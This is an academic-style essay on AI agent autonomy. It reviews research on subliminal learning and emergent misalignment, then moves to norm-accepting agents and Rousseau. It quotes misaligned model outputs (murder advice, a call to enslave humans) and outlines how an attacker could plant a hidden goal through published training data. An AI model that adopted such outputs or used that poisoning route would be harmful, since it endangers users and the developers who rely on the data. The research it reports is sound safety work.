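Cloud and colleagues published the journal version in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and students trained on the teacher's numbers named its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite, gave that answer 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

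Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers want, after removing numbers with negative associations. The students still produced harmful answers. One told a user who was tired of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which became the title of a Live Science article. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, compared the result to students in a basket-weaving class becoming gamblers because their professor gambles, although he never mentions gambling. The comparison omits the important fact that the teacher and student in these experiments are usually copies of the same model.

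### Why copies influence each other

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, summarises it as showing that a training step in which the student imitates any output of the teacher moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

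Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the core of the argument in symbols. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start. The teacher acquires its trait when training changes its weights by a small amount Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output that the student will imitate changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

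δ = η JᵀJΔ

Here η is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, which turns a difference in outputs back into changes in weights. Multiplying the two models' changes weight by weight and adding up the products shows whether they moved in similar directions:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The sum can't be negative because the right-hand side contains a square. It is zero only if the teacher's training left the imitated outputs unchanged. If the teacher acquired its trait from a single small training step, the student's step also makes it slightly better at whatever the teacher learned, even though the student has never seen that task.

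Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b. The number it writes depends on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on 3a + b. Training one copy, the teacher, to prefer owls raises its a by 0.3 and its b by 0.1, so its preference rises by 1 and its number by 0.4. A second copy, the student, starts with the original weights and is trained to match the teacher's number. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each by 0.2 to get the increase of 0.4. This also raises the student's preference for owls by 3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, although its training data never mentioned owls.

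If the student's fondness for owls had depended on a − b, the same step would have matched the number exactly and left the fondness unchanged. For the fondness to transfer, the weights must therefore have the same functions in both models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues similarly that in large networks, the student must share the structures that turn a bias into a shift in the numbers, or training on those numbers won't give it the same bias.

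The theorem assumes identical starting weights, very small weight changes and a student that imitates the teacher's outputs directly. It covers one training step and doesn't specify how much of the trait the student will acquire. The owl experiment departs from these assumptions. The student takes many steps and trains on a filtered sample of numbers, not the probabilities behind them. The researchers also gave the teacher its trait by instruction, without changing its weights. The theorem therefore helps explain the result but doesn't strictly predict it.

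In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora tested the explanation over many training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher, but learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. On most steps, imitating the teacher also pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before. This is strong evidence for the explanation in a small network when the teacher and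 student start with the same weights.

The explanation weakens when the teacher changes a lot. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with similar networks, the students did better at first as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, then worse.

### How far subliminal learning extends

Independent researchers have reproduced the effect, but it varies by trait and model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, training each student on 10,000 filtered answers (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, September 2026). The strongest results were for politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured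 elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal, and a model called Ministral hardly changed.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a fine-tuning method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student that had learned a liking for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the same instruction as in training, but in 12.9% with no instruction.

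*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect in Pythia, a small model, after training all its weights, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA. The paper also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. For each teacher-student pair, it compared students of a biased teacher with control students.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
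|---|---|---|
| Same finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial random weights, original training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The theorem's assumption of a shared start holds only in the top row, where both models begin fine-tuning from identical weights. The other rows don't contradict the theorem, which covers only models with a shared start, but they show that the effect can occur without one, although it is usually much weaker. In another version of the experiment, where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities can include the names of animals, and removing the names from the calculation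 greatly reduced the effect.

It isn't clear which feature of the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but students based on OLMo acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models, so the signal may lie partly in how often each number appears and partly in the order of the numbers, depending on the model.

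The effect also occurs with training data other than numbers, and it can pass on skills as well as preferences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in students trained on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, though it was strong for only two of the five animals tested. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%.

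### Insecure code and hostile answers

In the other experiment, the training examples did contain something bad, but the model also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues, who published the journal version in *Nature* in January 2026, called this "emergent misalignment". Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. On other questions, it sometimes gave violent advice.

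*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that control models trained on secure code didn't become hostile, and neither did those trained on insecure code when the request gave an educational reason for it. The hostility therefore depends on whether the assistant in the training examples is helping or harming the user, not just on whether the code is insecure.

Framing has a similar effect even without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by putting eight examples of harmful advice about money or sport into a model's prompt and then asking the model about other things. About a third of its answers were misaligned when the prompt presented the examples as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with about 1% when it presented the same advice as documents.

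### Competing explanations

Betley and colleagues suggested that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general. Other researchers looked for the mechanism inside the models, and one group found features that resemble a "misaligned persona", as if training had made the model play a villain. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned models develop similar patterns of internal activity when they misbehave, and that a pattern taken from one model can suppress bad behaviour in another.

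Li, Dai and colleagues dispute both accounts in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal activity on each of 822 test questions resembled its activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such trend.

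They also found that the supposedly shared pattern differs between some models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the patterns from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from the medical-advice and insecure-code models scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code pattern from the medical-advice model made it misbehave more.

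These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning turns the whole model into a villain, but weaker evidence against the idea that the villain appears mainly in response to questions that resemble the training examples. The distance measure predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why a model that has learned to write flawed code becomes hostile instead of merely careless.

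Li and colleagues (2026) point out that Betley's main test had only eight questions, so its 20% figure isn't an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training a model on risky financial advice, then tried to reverse it. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to be enough, and the model then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and training on risky advice could produce the effect again.

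### Influence through weights and through reasons

Other agents can influence Castelfranchi's agent only through its beliefs. In the owl experiment, training on numbers changed the student model's preference directly, without giving it any claim about owls to believe or doubt, or any reason to like them.

If Tomas convinces Ana of something, his argument affects her because of its content. It should therefore have some force for anyone who understands it, and a good rebuttal should weaken it. The teacher's numbers contain no evidence about owls. They change the student because its weights resemble the teacher's, and they may do little or nothing to a model with different weights. The two influences differ in this way even if both are physical, since Ana's brain changes too.

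The effects also depend on details that are irrelevant to whether a preference or advice is good. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples in a different format without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Answer length mattered in Rao's experiments, and the standing instruction mattered in Nief's. People are also sensitive to presentation, so this is a difference of degree, but such details should matter much less if the models were assessing the content.

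Emergent misalignment is a harder case, because the examples do carry relevant information. Thousands of exchanges in which an assistant slips flaws into a user's code are evidence about how the assistant is supposed to behave. The educational control fits this reading, since the model learned something different from the same kind of code when the request had a different stated purpose. But evidence that the assistant is meant to be malicious is at most a reason to play that part, not a reason to think that humans should be enslaved.

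Text in a prompt can also influence a model without giving it a reason. The eight pieces of harmful advice in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* didn't change any weights, and the model could "read" them in full, but they contained no argument for giving such advice.

The student resembles Mele's Beth, but Beth had long been able to assess values, and her brainwashers bypassed that ability. It is uncertain whether language models have a comparable ability. If the student has none, fine-tuning didn't take away its control over the preference, because it never had that control.

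A model could in principle have some protection against this kind of influence, though looking at the numbers isn't enough. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing. But the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) can roughly reconstruct the teacher's instruction from its data, even when the data hardly change the student. An agent that used such a method to check new data before learning from them, and could refuse them, would have something like Castelfranchi's first filter for its own training.

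### Is a model that departs from its designer's intentions independent?

An agent diverges from its designer when it behaves in ways the designer didn't intend. The hostile version of GPT-4o clearly did. OpenAI had trained the original model to be helpful, and Betley's team trained it to write insecure code, so neither intended it to recommend enslaving humanity. Learning seems to have changed what the model favours, whereas in Samuel's checkers program it changed the weights but not the goal Samuel had set.

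One can reasonably argue that this is independence, because Castelfranchi required that an autonomous agent's own goals not derive from another agent's will, and nobody willed the hostility. The owl preference fails this test if researchers chose it, but a trait that spreads by accident from one model to another might not. The fact that training caused the hostile answers doesn't count against this argument, because training also caused the polite ones.

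But a clock that runs slow also departs from its maker's intention, and it doesn't govern itself. The condition about another agent's will is only one of Castelfranchi's conditions, and the model fails others because training changed its dispositions without going through its beliefs. Like Natalie after the electromagnetic storm, the model can lack control over what it has become even if no other agent planned the result. Comparing the trait with the polite answers doesn't help either, because neither disposition is autonomous if both came from training that the model couldn't assess.

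A model can diverge from one agent because another controls it. Hollinsworth described to Live Science how an attacker could give a model a hidden goal, use it to write useful-looking training data, and publish that data. Developers who fine-tuned the same original model on the data could then end up with a model that has the attacker's goal. It would be independent of its developers only because the attacker had shaped its goal. Betley's team similarly determined whether GPT-4o became hostile by changing the stated purpose of the code in its training data.

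An agent can also be autonomous without diverging from others. A daughter may learn honesty from her parents, question it as an adult and decide to keep it, as they hoped she would. Her honesty is her own because she could have given it up if she had found good reasons to.

An experiment could test whether a language model holds a preference for particular reasons. One student model would train on numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers owls, and another would read arguments for preferring owls, until both named owls as their favorite animal equally often. The experimenter would then refute the arguments. If the second student's preference weakened and the first student's didn't, only the second would have held its preference because of the arguments.

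A developer has good reason to retrain a hostile model on good advice, which may bring it back to what she intended. But retraining changes the model's weights in the same way as the training that made it hostile, so even if the model becomes less divergent, it does not become more autonomous.

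## Agents that decide which norms to accept

Fine-tuning can change what a model favours without presenting it with a rule, whereas a norm is a rule that some agents can reject. Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and the computer scientist Frank Dignum described such an agent in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998). They treated norms much as Castelfranchi had treated requests. To accept a norm, the agent must first believe that the norm exists and applies to it, and must then have a goal of its own that obeying the norm would serve.

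### Rules an agent can't break

The simplest way to make software agents follow a rule is to leave them no alternative. In 1992, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for robots, such as which side to keep to when two robots meet. A robot with such a law built in can't break it and has no representation of it as a law.

Conte and Castelfranchi used a built-in norm themselves in a simulation from 1995, which Neumann (2008), in *Homo Socionicus*, describes in a survey of such models. Fifty agents searched for food on a grid of 100 squares. Each step cost an agent 1 unit of strength and each meal gave it 40. An agent could also attack a neighbour that was eating, which cost both of them 4 units, and the winner got the food. The simulation had three versions:

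- Blind agents attacked whenever they found no other food, even if they were bound to lose.
- Strategic agents attacked only agents that were no stronger than themselves.
- Normative agents followed a "finder-keeper" rule. An agent owned the food it had found, and the others didn't attack it while it ate its own food.

The normative agents fought least and had the highest average strength, and strength was distributed most equally among them. Neumann calls them "normative automata" because they can't deliberate about the norm or deviate from it. So a norm can benefit a society even if its members can't question it.

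Built-in norms work less well when conditions change. Criado, Argente and colleagues explain in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* that a programmed norm can become obsolete and that an agent may meet others that follow different norms. For example, a finder-keeper agent that wandered into a group of blind attackers would keep respecting their property while they took its food.

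A designer who sets out to make violations impossible also sees no need to plan for them, which is a problem if they happen anyway. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) therefore argue in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* that norms are soft constraints, which agents can break, and that the system has to deal with agents that break them. It may punish violations or reward good behaviour, and either way somebody has to monitor the agents.

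### Accepting a norm and complying with it

Norm autonomy, the highest level of autonomy, is the capacity to recognise a norm, accept or reject it, obey or violate it, and issue it to others. An agent can change its behaviour without recognising a norm. In a simulation that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1986, players cheat less when others punish cheating. Neumann points out that these players don't know any norms and are only trying to get the best payoff, even though an outside observer can describe their behaviour as following a norm.

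Accepting a norm is different from complying with it. An agent accepts a norm when it takes on the goal of obeying it, and complies when it does what the norm requires. A driver who accepts the speed limit may still break it to get an injured child to hospital. Another driver may comply without accepting the limit, because he thinks it is absurd but is stuck behind a lorry.

Behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent has accepted a norm. An observer would learn more from what the two drivers do on the way home, when the child is safe and the lorry has gone.

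### How one goal leads to another

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum explain acceptance with a general rule about how agents acquire goals. If an agent x has a goal q while some condition r holds, and x believes that p is instrumental to q, then p becomes a candidate goal for x. In symbols:

Goal(x, q | r) and Bel(x, Instr(p, q)) → Candidate-goal(x, p)

Suppose Ana wants to finish her accounts (q) as long as she works for the firm (r), and believes she needs Tomas's records to do it. Getting the records (p) then becomes a goal, but only a candidate one, because it may conflict with something else she wants and she may decide against it. She wants the records only for the accounts, so she has no reason to keep this goal if she leaves the firm.

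The rule covers other agents' goals if p is that someone else gets what he wants. Ana's reason for helping Tomas with his figures had this form. It covers norms if p is that x obeys a norm N:

Goal(x, q | r) and Bel(x, N is a norm for x) and Bel(x, Instr(obeying N, q)) → Candidate-goal(x, obeying N)

The new clause is the belief that N is a norm for x. An agent needs tests for forming that belief, because it shouldn't form it every time somebody says "must". One test, of the norm's basis, is whether the new norm follows from one the agent already recognises. The other, of the issuer's authority, is whether the issuer is entitled to make norms on this subject for these agents.

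### A purchasing agent meets a new rule

Suppose Ana's firm uses a program to buy spare parts for its ships on an electronic marketplace. The program receives a message that buyers must keep every request for bids open for 24 hours. Until now, it has usually closed bidding as soon as it got a good price.

At first, the program knows only that somebody wants buyers to wait. It looks for a basis in the norms it already recognises. The marketplace's terms require buyers to treat sellers fairly, but they don't mention time limits, and buyers could treat sellers fairly with a two-hour limit. This basis is doubtful, so the program checks who issued the message. It came from the marketplace's operator, and the terms allow the operator to set bidding procedures for registered buyers. The program concludes that the message states a norm.

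The same message from a large seller would have failed the test of authority, though the program could still have treated it as a request. An order from the operator that buyers use a certain bank would also have failed, because the terms give the operator no authority over banking. The program might reasonably also check whom the rule benefits. If the operator secretly owned a seller that was slow to bid, it might have used a real power for a private purpose.

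The program also has to work out whether the norm applies to its case. It is a registered buyer, so the norm applies, but only when it asks for bids, so it can still buy a box of filters at the listed price without waiting.

The program next decides whether to accept the norm. Its goal is to buy parts cheaply while the firm uses this marketplace. It believes that more sellers will bid if buyers wait, which would lower prices, but this doesn't give it a reason to obey. One buyer's patience hardly affects how many sellers join, so the program could let the other buyers wait and still enjoy the lower prices. It needs to believe that its *own* obedience will help. Suppose sellers can see each buyer's record and offer better prices to those who keep to the rules. Obeying is then instrumental to buying cheaply, so it becomes a candidate goal. The program has no reason to reject it and accepts the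 norm.

For two weeks, the program complies. It is in no hurry for the parts, and a day's delay costs the firm almost nothing.

Then a ship's cooling pump fails at two in the afternoon, and the ship is due to sail at ten that night. The program asks for bids, and an hour later a seller in the same port offers a suitable pump. The program closes the bidding and buys the pump, accepting a €500 fine and slight damage to its record, because waiting until the next afternoon would cost the firm €30,000.

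The program has violated a norm that it still accepts. It recognises the fine as the penalty for what it did, and it keeps its next request open for the full 24 hours. A program with the rule built in would have left the ship in port. A program with no concept of a norm could also have bought the pump, but would have counted the €500 as part of the price.

The program can also demand that others follow the norm. If a rival buyer's program closes its bidding early, Ana's program can object or report it to the operator. It has a reason to do so because waiting is a burden, and it would be at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't wait too.

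### Fear as a reason to accept

Suppose the operator also requires buyers to publish the highest price they are willing to pay. It has the authority to do so, and the program recognises the requirement as a norm. But sellers would then charge the firm its highest price. Obeying would serve none of the program's goals, so the program rejects the norm.

The operator replies that it will expel any buyer that doesn't publish its highest price. Staying on the marketplace is one of the program's goals, so obeying now serves that goal and becomes a candidate goal itself. If obeying outweighs the other candidates, the program accepts the norm by the same rule as before, without changing its assessment of the norm's merits.

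The goal-generation rule seems to erase an important difference between wanting to do the right thing and wanting to reach some further end. Boella and colleagues cite the sociologist Göran Therborn, for whom normative action comes from the first motive. Castelfranchi made a similar point with his example of a bus passenger, who could give up his seat for two dollars without acknowledging anyone's right to it. Under the goal-generation rule, the payment is a good enough reason.

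The rule allows Therborn's kind of action, since an agent's goal q could be to do what legitimate norms require, but the goal doesn't have to be of that kind. To find out why an agent accepts a norm, one would have to know which goal supports its acceptance. For instance, the operator could announce that it will no longer expel anyone and see which buyers stop publishing their prices, since those buyers had accepted the norm to avoid expulsion.

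However, accepting a norm out of fear isn't obviously less autonomous. The program weighed the threat correctly and could have left. Ana was in the same position when she approved the inflated invoice to get her contract signed. Her judgement worked properly, and her manager still got what he wanted. The goal-generation rule describes how such an agent reasons, but not how much power others have over its options.

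### The perfect imitator

An agent whose only goal is to be like another agent is a harder case for the rule. Suppose a small firm buys a purchasing program whose only goal is to be like the largest buyer on the marketplace. When the large buyer orders ship pumps, the program believes that ordering them would make it more like that buyer, so ordering pumps becomes a candidate goal. The program has no other goals that could conflict with this one, so it orders the pumps even though its owner has no ships.

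The imitator satisfies the rule every time. It adopts each new goal because that goal serves one it already has, and others have changed its goals only through its beliefs. It therefore counts as goal-autonomous, even though the large buyer determines everything it does.

The four capacities don't exclude the imitator either. It can recognise the 24-hour norm, and it accepts the norm if the large buyer does. It violates the norm when the large buyer does, and objects to other buyers' violations when the large buyer objects. The imitator's answer is never in doubt, but concluding from this that it can't really accept or reject anything requires a stronger idea of acceptance than the rule provides.

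Giving the imitator a second goal, such as saving money, would make it more autonomous only if that goal sometimes outweighed its desire to be like the large buyer. Otherwise, it would behave exactly as before.

A test could therefore vary what the large buyer wants and keep everything else the same. If the imitator's goals change to match in every case, it isn't autonomous from the large buyer. If it refuses to follow in some cases, for reasons the large buyer didn't supply, it has some autonomy. The measure of outside influence from information theory could show how closely the two agents' goals match, but not whether the imitator had a reason for refusing.

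This test alone would misclassify some agents. A carpenter's apprentice may copy her master in every detail for a year because she wants to become a good carpenter and believes he is one. Her behaviour follows his as closely as the imitator's follows the large buyer's, but she would stop copying him if his chairs began to collapse. Her goal of being like him depends on another goal and on a belief that she can check.

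The rule therefore needs a further condition on the top-level goal. An agent is autonomous from y in its goals only if it has another goal or a source of evidence that y does not control and that could lead it to stop following y. The apprentice meets this condition, but the imitator does not.

The condition does not start a regress like the one that troubled Frankfurt, because autonomy here is autonomy from a particular agent. The apprentice is autonomous from her master if something outside his control can end her imitation. If her parents instilled her wish to be a good carpenter, that bears on her autonomy from them, not from him. Someone programmed the imitator to have its one goal, so it has no more autonomy from its programmer than from the large buyer.

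Castelfranchi's 1995 conditions partly address this. They require an agent to decide between conflicting goals, whereas the imitator has conflicts only when the large buyer has them, and can then wait to see what the large buyer does. But the conditions don't explicitly require an agent to be able to give up the goal from which all its other goals derive.

### Weighing one's own view against the group's

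Few agents copy others completely or ignore them completely. Harko Verhagen studied the range in between in his thesis *Norm Autonomous Agents* (2000) and in the article *Simulation of the Learning of Norms* (2001). He wanted to know how a group's behaviour could be predictable while its members stayed autonomous. According to Boella and colleagues, including Verhagen, the thesis considers three solutions. The first is central control, which seriously threatens the agents' autonomy. The second is built-in social laws, which place the control inside each agent. The third is a form of coordination in which agents can learn norms, and Verhagen's simulations explore it.

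Neumann describes a group of agents that decide which norms to accept. One of them is the leader. They live on a grid whose squares contain resource A, resource B or nothing. An agent can do nothing, move, or consume a resource. It scores each action by multiplying the action's value by the probability that the action will succeed.

Each agent has two sets of scores. Its self-model contains its own evaluations, and its group-model contains what it takes the group's evaluations to be. The agent combines them with a number a between 0 and 1, which Verhagen calls its autonomy:

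combined score = a × own score + (1 − a) × group score

The agent chooses the action with the highest combined score, announces its choice to the group and carries it out. The other members then send it their evaluations of the situation. After receiving a certain number of evaluations, it updates its group-model, giving the leader's evaluations the most weight. It updates its self-model separately, based on the payoff it received.

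Suppose an agent with an autonomy of 0.6 has to choose between the two resources. It then hears from two ordinary members, who both score A at 8 and B at 5, and from the leader, who scores A at 3 and B at 9. Assume for simplicity that the leader's comment counts twice and that the agent replaces its group-model with the weighted average of their scores.

| | Resource A | Resource B |
|---|---|---|
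| Agent's own score | 10 | 6 |
| Group score, before the comments | 2 | 9 |
| Combined score, before | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Group score, after the comments | 5.5 | 7 |
| Combined score, after | 8.2 | 6.4 |

Before the comments, the agent prefers A but chooses B because it believes that the group strongly favours B. From the comments, it learns that it had overestimated how strongly the group favours B, and it chooses A. Its own evaluations and the way it combines the two sets of scores stay the same. An agent with an autonomy above about 0.64 would have chosen A from the start.

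With this mechanism, others can influence an agent's choices through its picture of the group, but they can't overwrite its own evaluations, which depend only on what happens to it. At an autonomy of 1, the picture has no effect on its choices, while at 0 the agent imitates the group as it imagines it.

### What the simulations found

Verhagen used two measures. The first, for the internalisation of norms, is based on the gap between an agent's two models. For one agent with n possible actions, the gap is

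(1/n) Σ |s − g|

where s is its own score for an action and g is the group score it assumes. Verhagen combined these gaps for all the agents, and a smaller total means more internalisation. The second measure, for the spreading of norms, is based on how far the agents' group-models deviate from the average group-model.

He tested three hypotheses: that agents with more autonomy are less predictable, that a more influential leader makes agents more predictable, and that agents are more predictable if each starts by assuming the group shares the agent's evaluations than if it starts with random assumptions about the group.

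Only the third hypothesis held on both measures. Giving agents more autonomy and giving the leader more influence each raised the spreading score, but more autonomy did not reduce internalisation and more influence did not increase it.

The way the simulation works may explain the result about autonomy, which suggests that agents can think for themselves and still take in the group's norms. The number a affects which action an agent chooses, but it doesn't directly affect how the agent updates either model. It can therefore change the gap between the models only indirectly, through the payoffs that follow from different choices.

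The gap is also a doubtful measure of internalisation. In the example above, the gap falls from 5.5 to 2.75 because the agent learns from the comments that the group agrees with it more than it had thought, not because it has internalised the group's norm. Two agents that separately discover that A is more nourishing will also end up with similar scores, without either influencing the other.

The third result has a similar weakness. An agent that initially assumes the group shares its evaluations starts with a gap of zero, so it unsurprisingly scores better on internalisation than an agent that starts with random assumptions, at least early on.

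Neumann also has doubts about the spreading measure. Verhagen took a high score to mean that the agents' behaviour was more varied, but the formula leaves out the agents' own evaluations, which also affect what they do. If a high score does mean more varied behaviour, a more influential leader made the group less predictable, the opposite of what Verhagen expected.

Neumann still considers the model an advance because it includes both a way for norms to pass between agents and a mechanism by which agents could internalise them. He objects that an agent in the model can lose an internalised norm from one moment to the next, whereas psychologists generally think such norms are hard to change. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of people, but the ability to give up a norm may be an advantage for autonomy, since Mele treats a person's inability to shed a value as one sign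 that it isn't her own.

These agents have less norm autonomy than the title of Verhagen's thesis suggests. They learn what others value but never check whether anyone is entitled to demand it, so they have no equivalent of the tests that the purchasing program applied to the operator's message. The simulation gives the leader's comments more weight whether or not the leader has earned it. The agents also don't choose their own level of autonomy, whereas van der Vecht's simulated firefighters could adjust how much they let others influence them.

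### Deciding when the facts are uncertain

The goal-generation rule produces candidate goals but doesn't specify how an agent should choose between them. One later design that addresses this is BOID, which Jan Broersen and colleagues developed in the early 2000s. It separates an agent's obligations from its desires and ranks them. A selfish agent puts its desires first, while a social one puts its obligations first. With a fixed ranking, however, the purchasing program would either break the 24-hour rule whenever the rule conflicted with its desires or never break it, even for the pump.

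Criado and colleagues criticise earlier norm-autonomous agents for relying on rigid procedures like these, on the assumption that a designer can work out the best decision for all circumstances in advance. They also object that most of these agents perceive their surroundings perfectly, in a world where the result of every action is certain. Their architecture, n-BDI, extends a common design in which an agent has beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). In n-BDI, all three come in degrees from 0 to 1. It also adds one component for the norms the agent has acquired and another for those currently relevant.

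A norm in n-BDI has seven parts: whether it obliges or forbids, what it obliges or forbids, which role it applies to, when it becomes active, when it expires, the sanction for breaking it and the reward for obeying it. In an example from Criado and colleagues, a norm obliges fireman agents in a burning building to abort a rescue that becomes too risky. The norm expires when the fire is out, and it has no sanction or reward.

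The fireman agent hears about this norm from three experts, who rate its importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. It combines their ratings into a value of 0.64, a little above their plain average of 0.58. It also believes to degree 0.5 that the present rescue is risky. It multiplies the two values to get the norm's relevance to this rescue, 0.32. If the agent could only class a rescue as risky or safe, it would have to treat the norm as either fully in force or not in force.

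The fireman must then decide whether to comply. It believes that it has a 50% chance of surviving if it aborts the rescue, and a 25% chance of saving one more victim if it continues. It wants both outcomes to the highest degree, 1. A simple way to compare the options is to multiply the strength of each desire by the chance of satisfying it. Aborting scores 0.5 and continuing 0.25, so the fireman has a reason of its own to comply, even without a sanction. If a victim were close enough to give it a 90% chance of a rescue, the same calculation would favour violating the norm, unless the norm itself had enough weight to change the result.

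This is closer than a fixed ranking to how the purchasing program reasoned about the pump. The same fireman agent can obey a norm in one building and violate it in the next, even if its designer foresaw neither building.

Other agents can still influence the outcome at two points. The fireman's estimate of the norm's importance depends on the experts, and Criado and colleagues mention that an agent may reject a norm when most other agents don't consider it important. If the experts agreed to play down the norm, they could lead the fireman to ignore it. Unless the fireman had some way to judge the experts, as Castelfranchi's agent judges its sources, it would resemble the imitator on this one question.

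The designer influences the agent's decisions by setting its desires. If the designer had set the fireman's desire to survive at 0.4 instead of 1, aborting would score only 0.2 in the simple calculation, and the fireman would go on with the rescue. The fireman would still have weighed the norm for itself, but it would have reached the decision its designer wanted.

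## Agent societies that make their own rules

Ana's purchasing program could accept or reject the marketplace's 24-hour rule, but it had no part in making the rule. A society's norm autonomy, unlike a single agent's, depends on who makes the rules. The idea comes from political philosophy, and researchers can now look for this kind of autonomy in groups of language models.

### Obeying a law one has made

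Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), looked for a form of association that protects its members with their combined strength while each of them still obeys only himself. He proposed that everyone give up all his rights to the whole community on the same terms. Nobody becomes subject to any particular person, because each member gains the same right over the others that he gives them over himself. The members make the laws together as citizens and obey them as subjects. Rousseau wrote that "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty", whereas acting on mere appetite is slavery. Kant's account of the will, which appeared 23 years later, has the same form, except that a single person both makes the law and obeys it.

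Members who voted against a law pose a difficulty. Suppose 40 fishers in Ana's harbour form a cooperative, and 30 of them vote to ban fishing on Sundays. The other ten must now obey a rule they opposed. Rousseau answers that majority voting rests on an earlier agreement that must have been unanimous, so the ten had already agreed to be bound by majority votes. He also distinguishes a person's particular will, which concerns his own interest, from the general will he has as a citizen. If he refuses to obey the general will, the others may compel him, which Rousseau notoriously describes as being "forced to be free".

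The first answer is better. A fisher who joined under majority rule can see why he should accept losing a vote. But if the others tell him that he really wanted the ban, he can no longer disagree with them, and anyone who claims to know the general will has an excuse to overrule him. Rousseau tried to prevent this by holding that a people can't hand over its sovereignty. He adds in Book II of The Social Contract (Standard Ebooks edition) that a single person's command is never a law, because a people subject to the laws "ought to be their author".

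Castoriadis asked less of the outvoted member. In an essay that Chto Delat republished, he wrote that someone living under society's law still gives herself the law if she can say, on reflection, that "this law is also mine". She doesn't have to approve of the law, as long as she had a real opportunity to take part in making it and putting it into effect. A fisher who argued against the ban, lost, and can raise the matter again next year meets this condition, but one who is always at sea when the cooperative meets does not, even though he formally has a vote.

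### Three tests

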